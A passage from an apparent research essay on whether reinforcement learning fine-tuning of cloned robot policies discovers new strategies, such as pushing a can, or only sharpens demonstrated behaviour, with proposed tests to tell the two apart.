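These results may mean that RL mostly refines what the clone already does, and most of the evidence from physical robots fits that interpretation. The EXPO-FT clones already succeeded about two-thirds of the time, and the MiDAS clones usually headed for the right objects. RL improved their timing, force and alignment. When swapped objects required a different approach, the MiDAS policies failed completely.

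The other reading is that RL discovers behaviour. Three examples support it: pushcut, the simulated robot that knocked over a cup instead of pouring from it, and the simulated hand that picked up a cube its operators had only pushed around the palm. Pushcut is the best of these examples for a cloned policy with a sparse reward, because the cup policy had no demonstrations and the cube policy had a shaped reward.

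The physical experiments above produced no such examples, but this is weak evidence against discovery because their designs made it unlikely. The robots made at most a few hundred attempts, limits kept corrections small, and in some cases people stepped in when something went wrong. These precautions are sensible on expensive hardware, but they also prevent the accidents from which a new strategy could develop. Li and colleagues, by contrast, could run attempts at little expense, used high randomness and did not penalise the policy for departing from the clone.

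The two readings also overlap. GRPO can only reinforce actions that the current policy samples. If the clone already pushed the can once in 100 attempts, RL amplified a rare behaviour, much as filtered cloning could have done. If it pushed once in a million, training must have changed the policy in several steps, each making the next more likely. The final behaviour would look the same. Li and colleagues' discussion of pushcut compares example episodes but gives no pushing rate for the clone, so it does not show which happened. Either way, the robot ended up with a strategy that was absent from the demonstrations, and no amount of further cloning of those demonstrations would have made that strategy dominant.

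### How to tell a new strategy from a better-executed one

Success rates cannot distinguish the three kinds of change, and distances between actions are not much better. At one decisive moment, the chunk that MiDAS chose was 4.54 units from the nearest of 33 chunks sampled from the clone, compared with 0.11 for filtered cloning and 0.02 for DSRL. But a change in timing can look as large as a change of strategy. If the gripper command runs from −1 for open to 1 for closed, closing the gripper five steps earlier is enough to produce a distance of √(5 × 2²), or 4.47. Thirty-three samples are also too few to detect rare behaviour reliably, since they would miss an action with a probability of 1 per cent about 72 per cent of the time.

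Recording what happens to the object would be more informative. For the can task, a program could log when the gripper holds the can, when the can leaves the table and which part of the robot touches it. An episode in which the can slides to the pot without leaving the table is a push, however the joints moved. If the sequence of contacts is the same as in the demonstrations and the paths match after differences in speed are removed, the policy has learned a faster version of the demonstrated behaviour. If the contacts come in the same order but their positions shift slightly, it has learned a local correction.

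Researchers would then need to run the original clone in the same scenes, with the same randomness as in training, and count its pushes. If there are none in 3,000 attempts, the clone's rate is probably below one in 1,000. That would still allow up to 150 accidental pushes in 150,000 training attempts, so ruling out simple amplification takes about as many test attempts as training did. A less demanding check is to save the first successful pushes during training and calculate how probable their actions were under the original clone, which is straightforward for a VLA that outputs tokens. It would also help to give filtered cloning the same number of attempts, because if it also learns to push, the clone already contained the behaviour.

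Finally, the researchers could make the demonstrated strategy impossible, for example by using a can too wide for the gripper. A policy that has only perfected its grip will fail, while one that has learned to push may still get the can to the pot.
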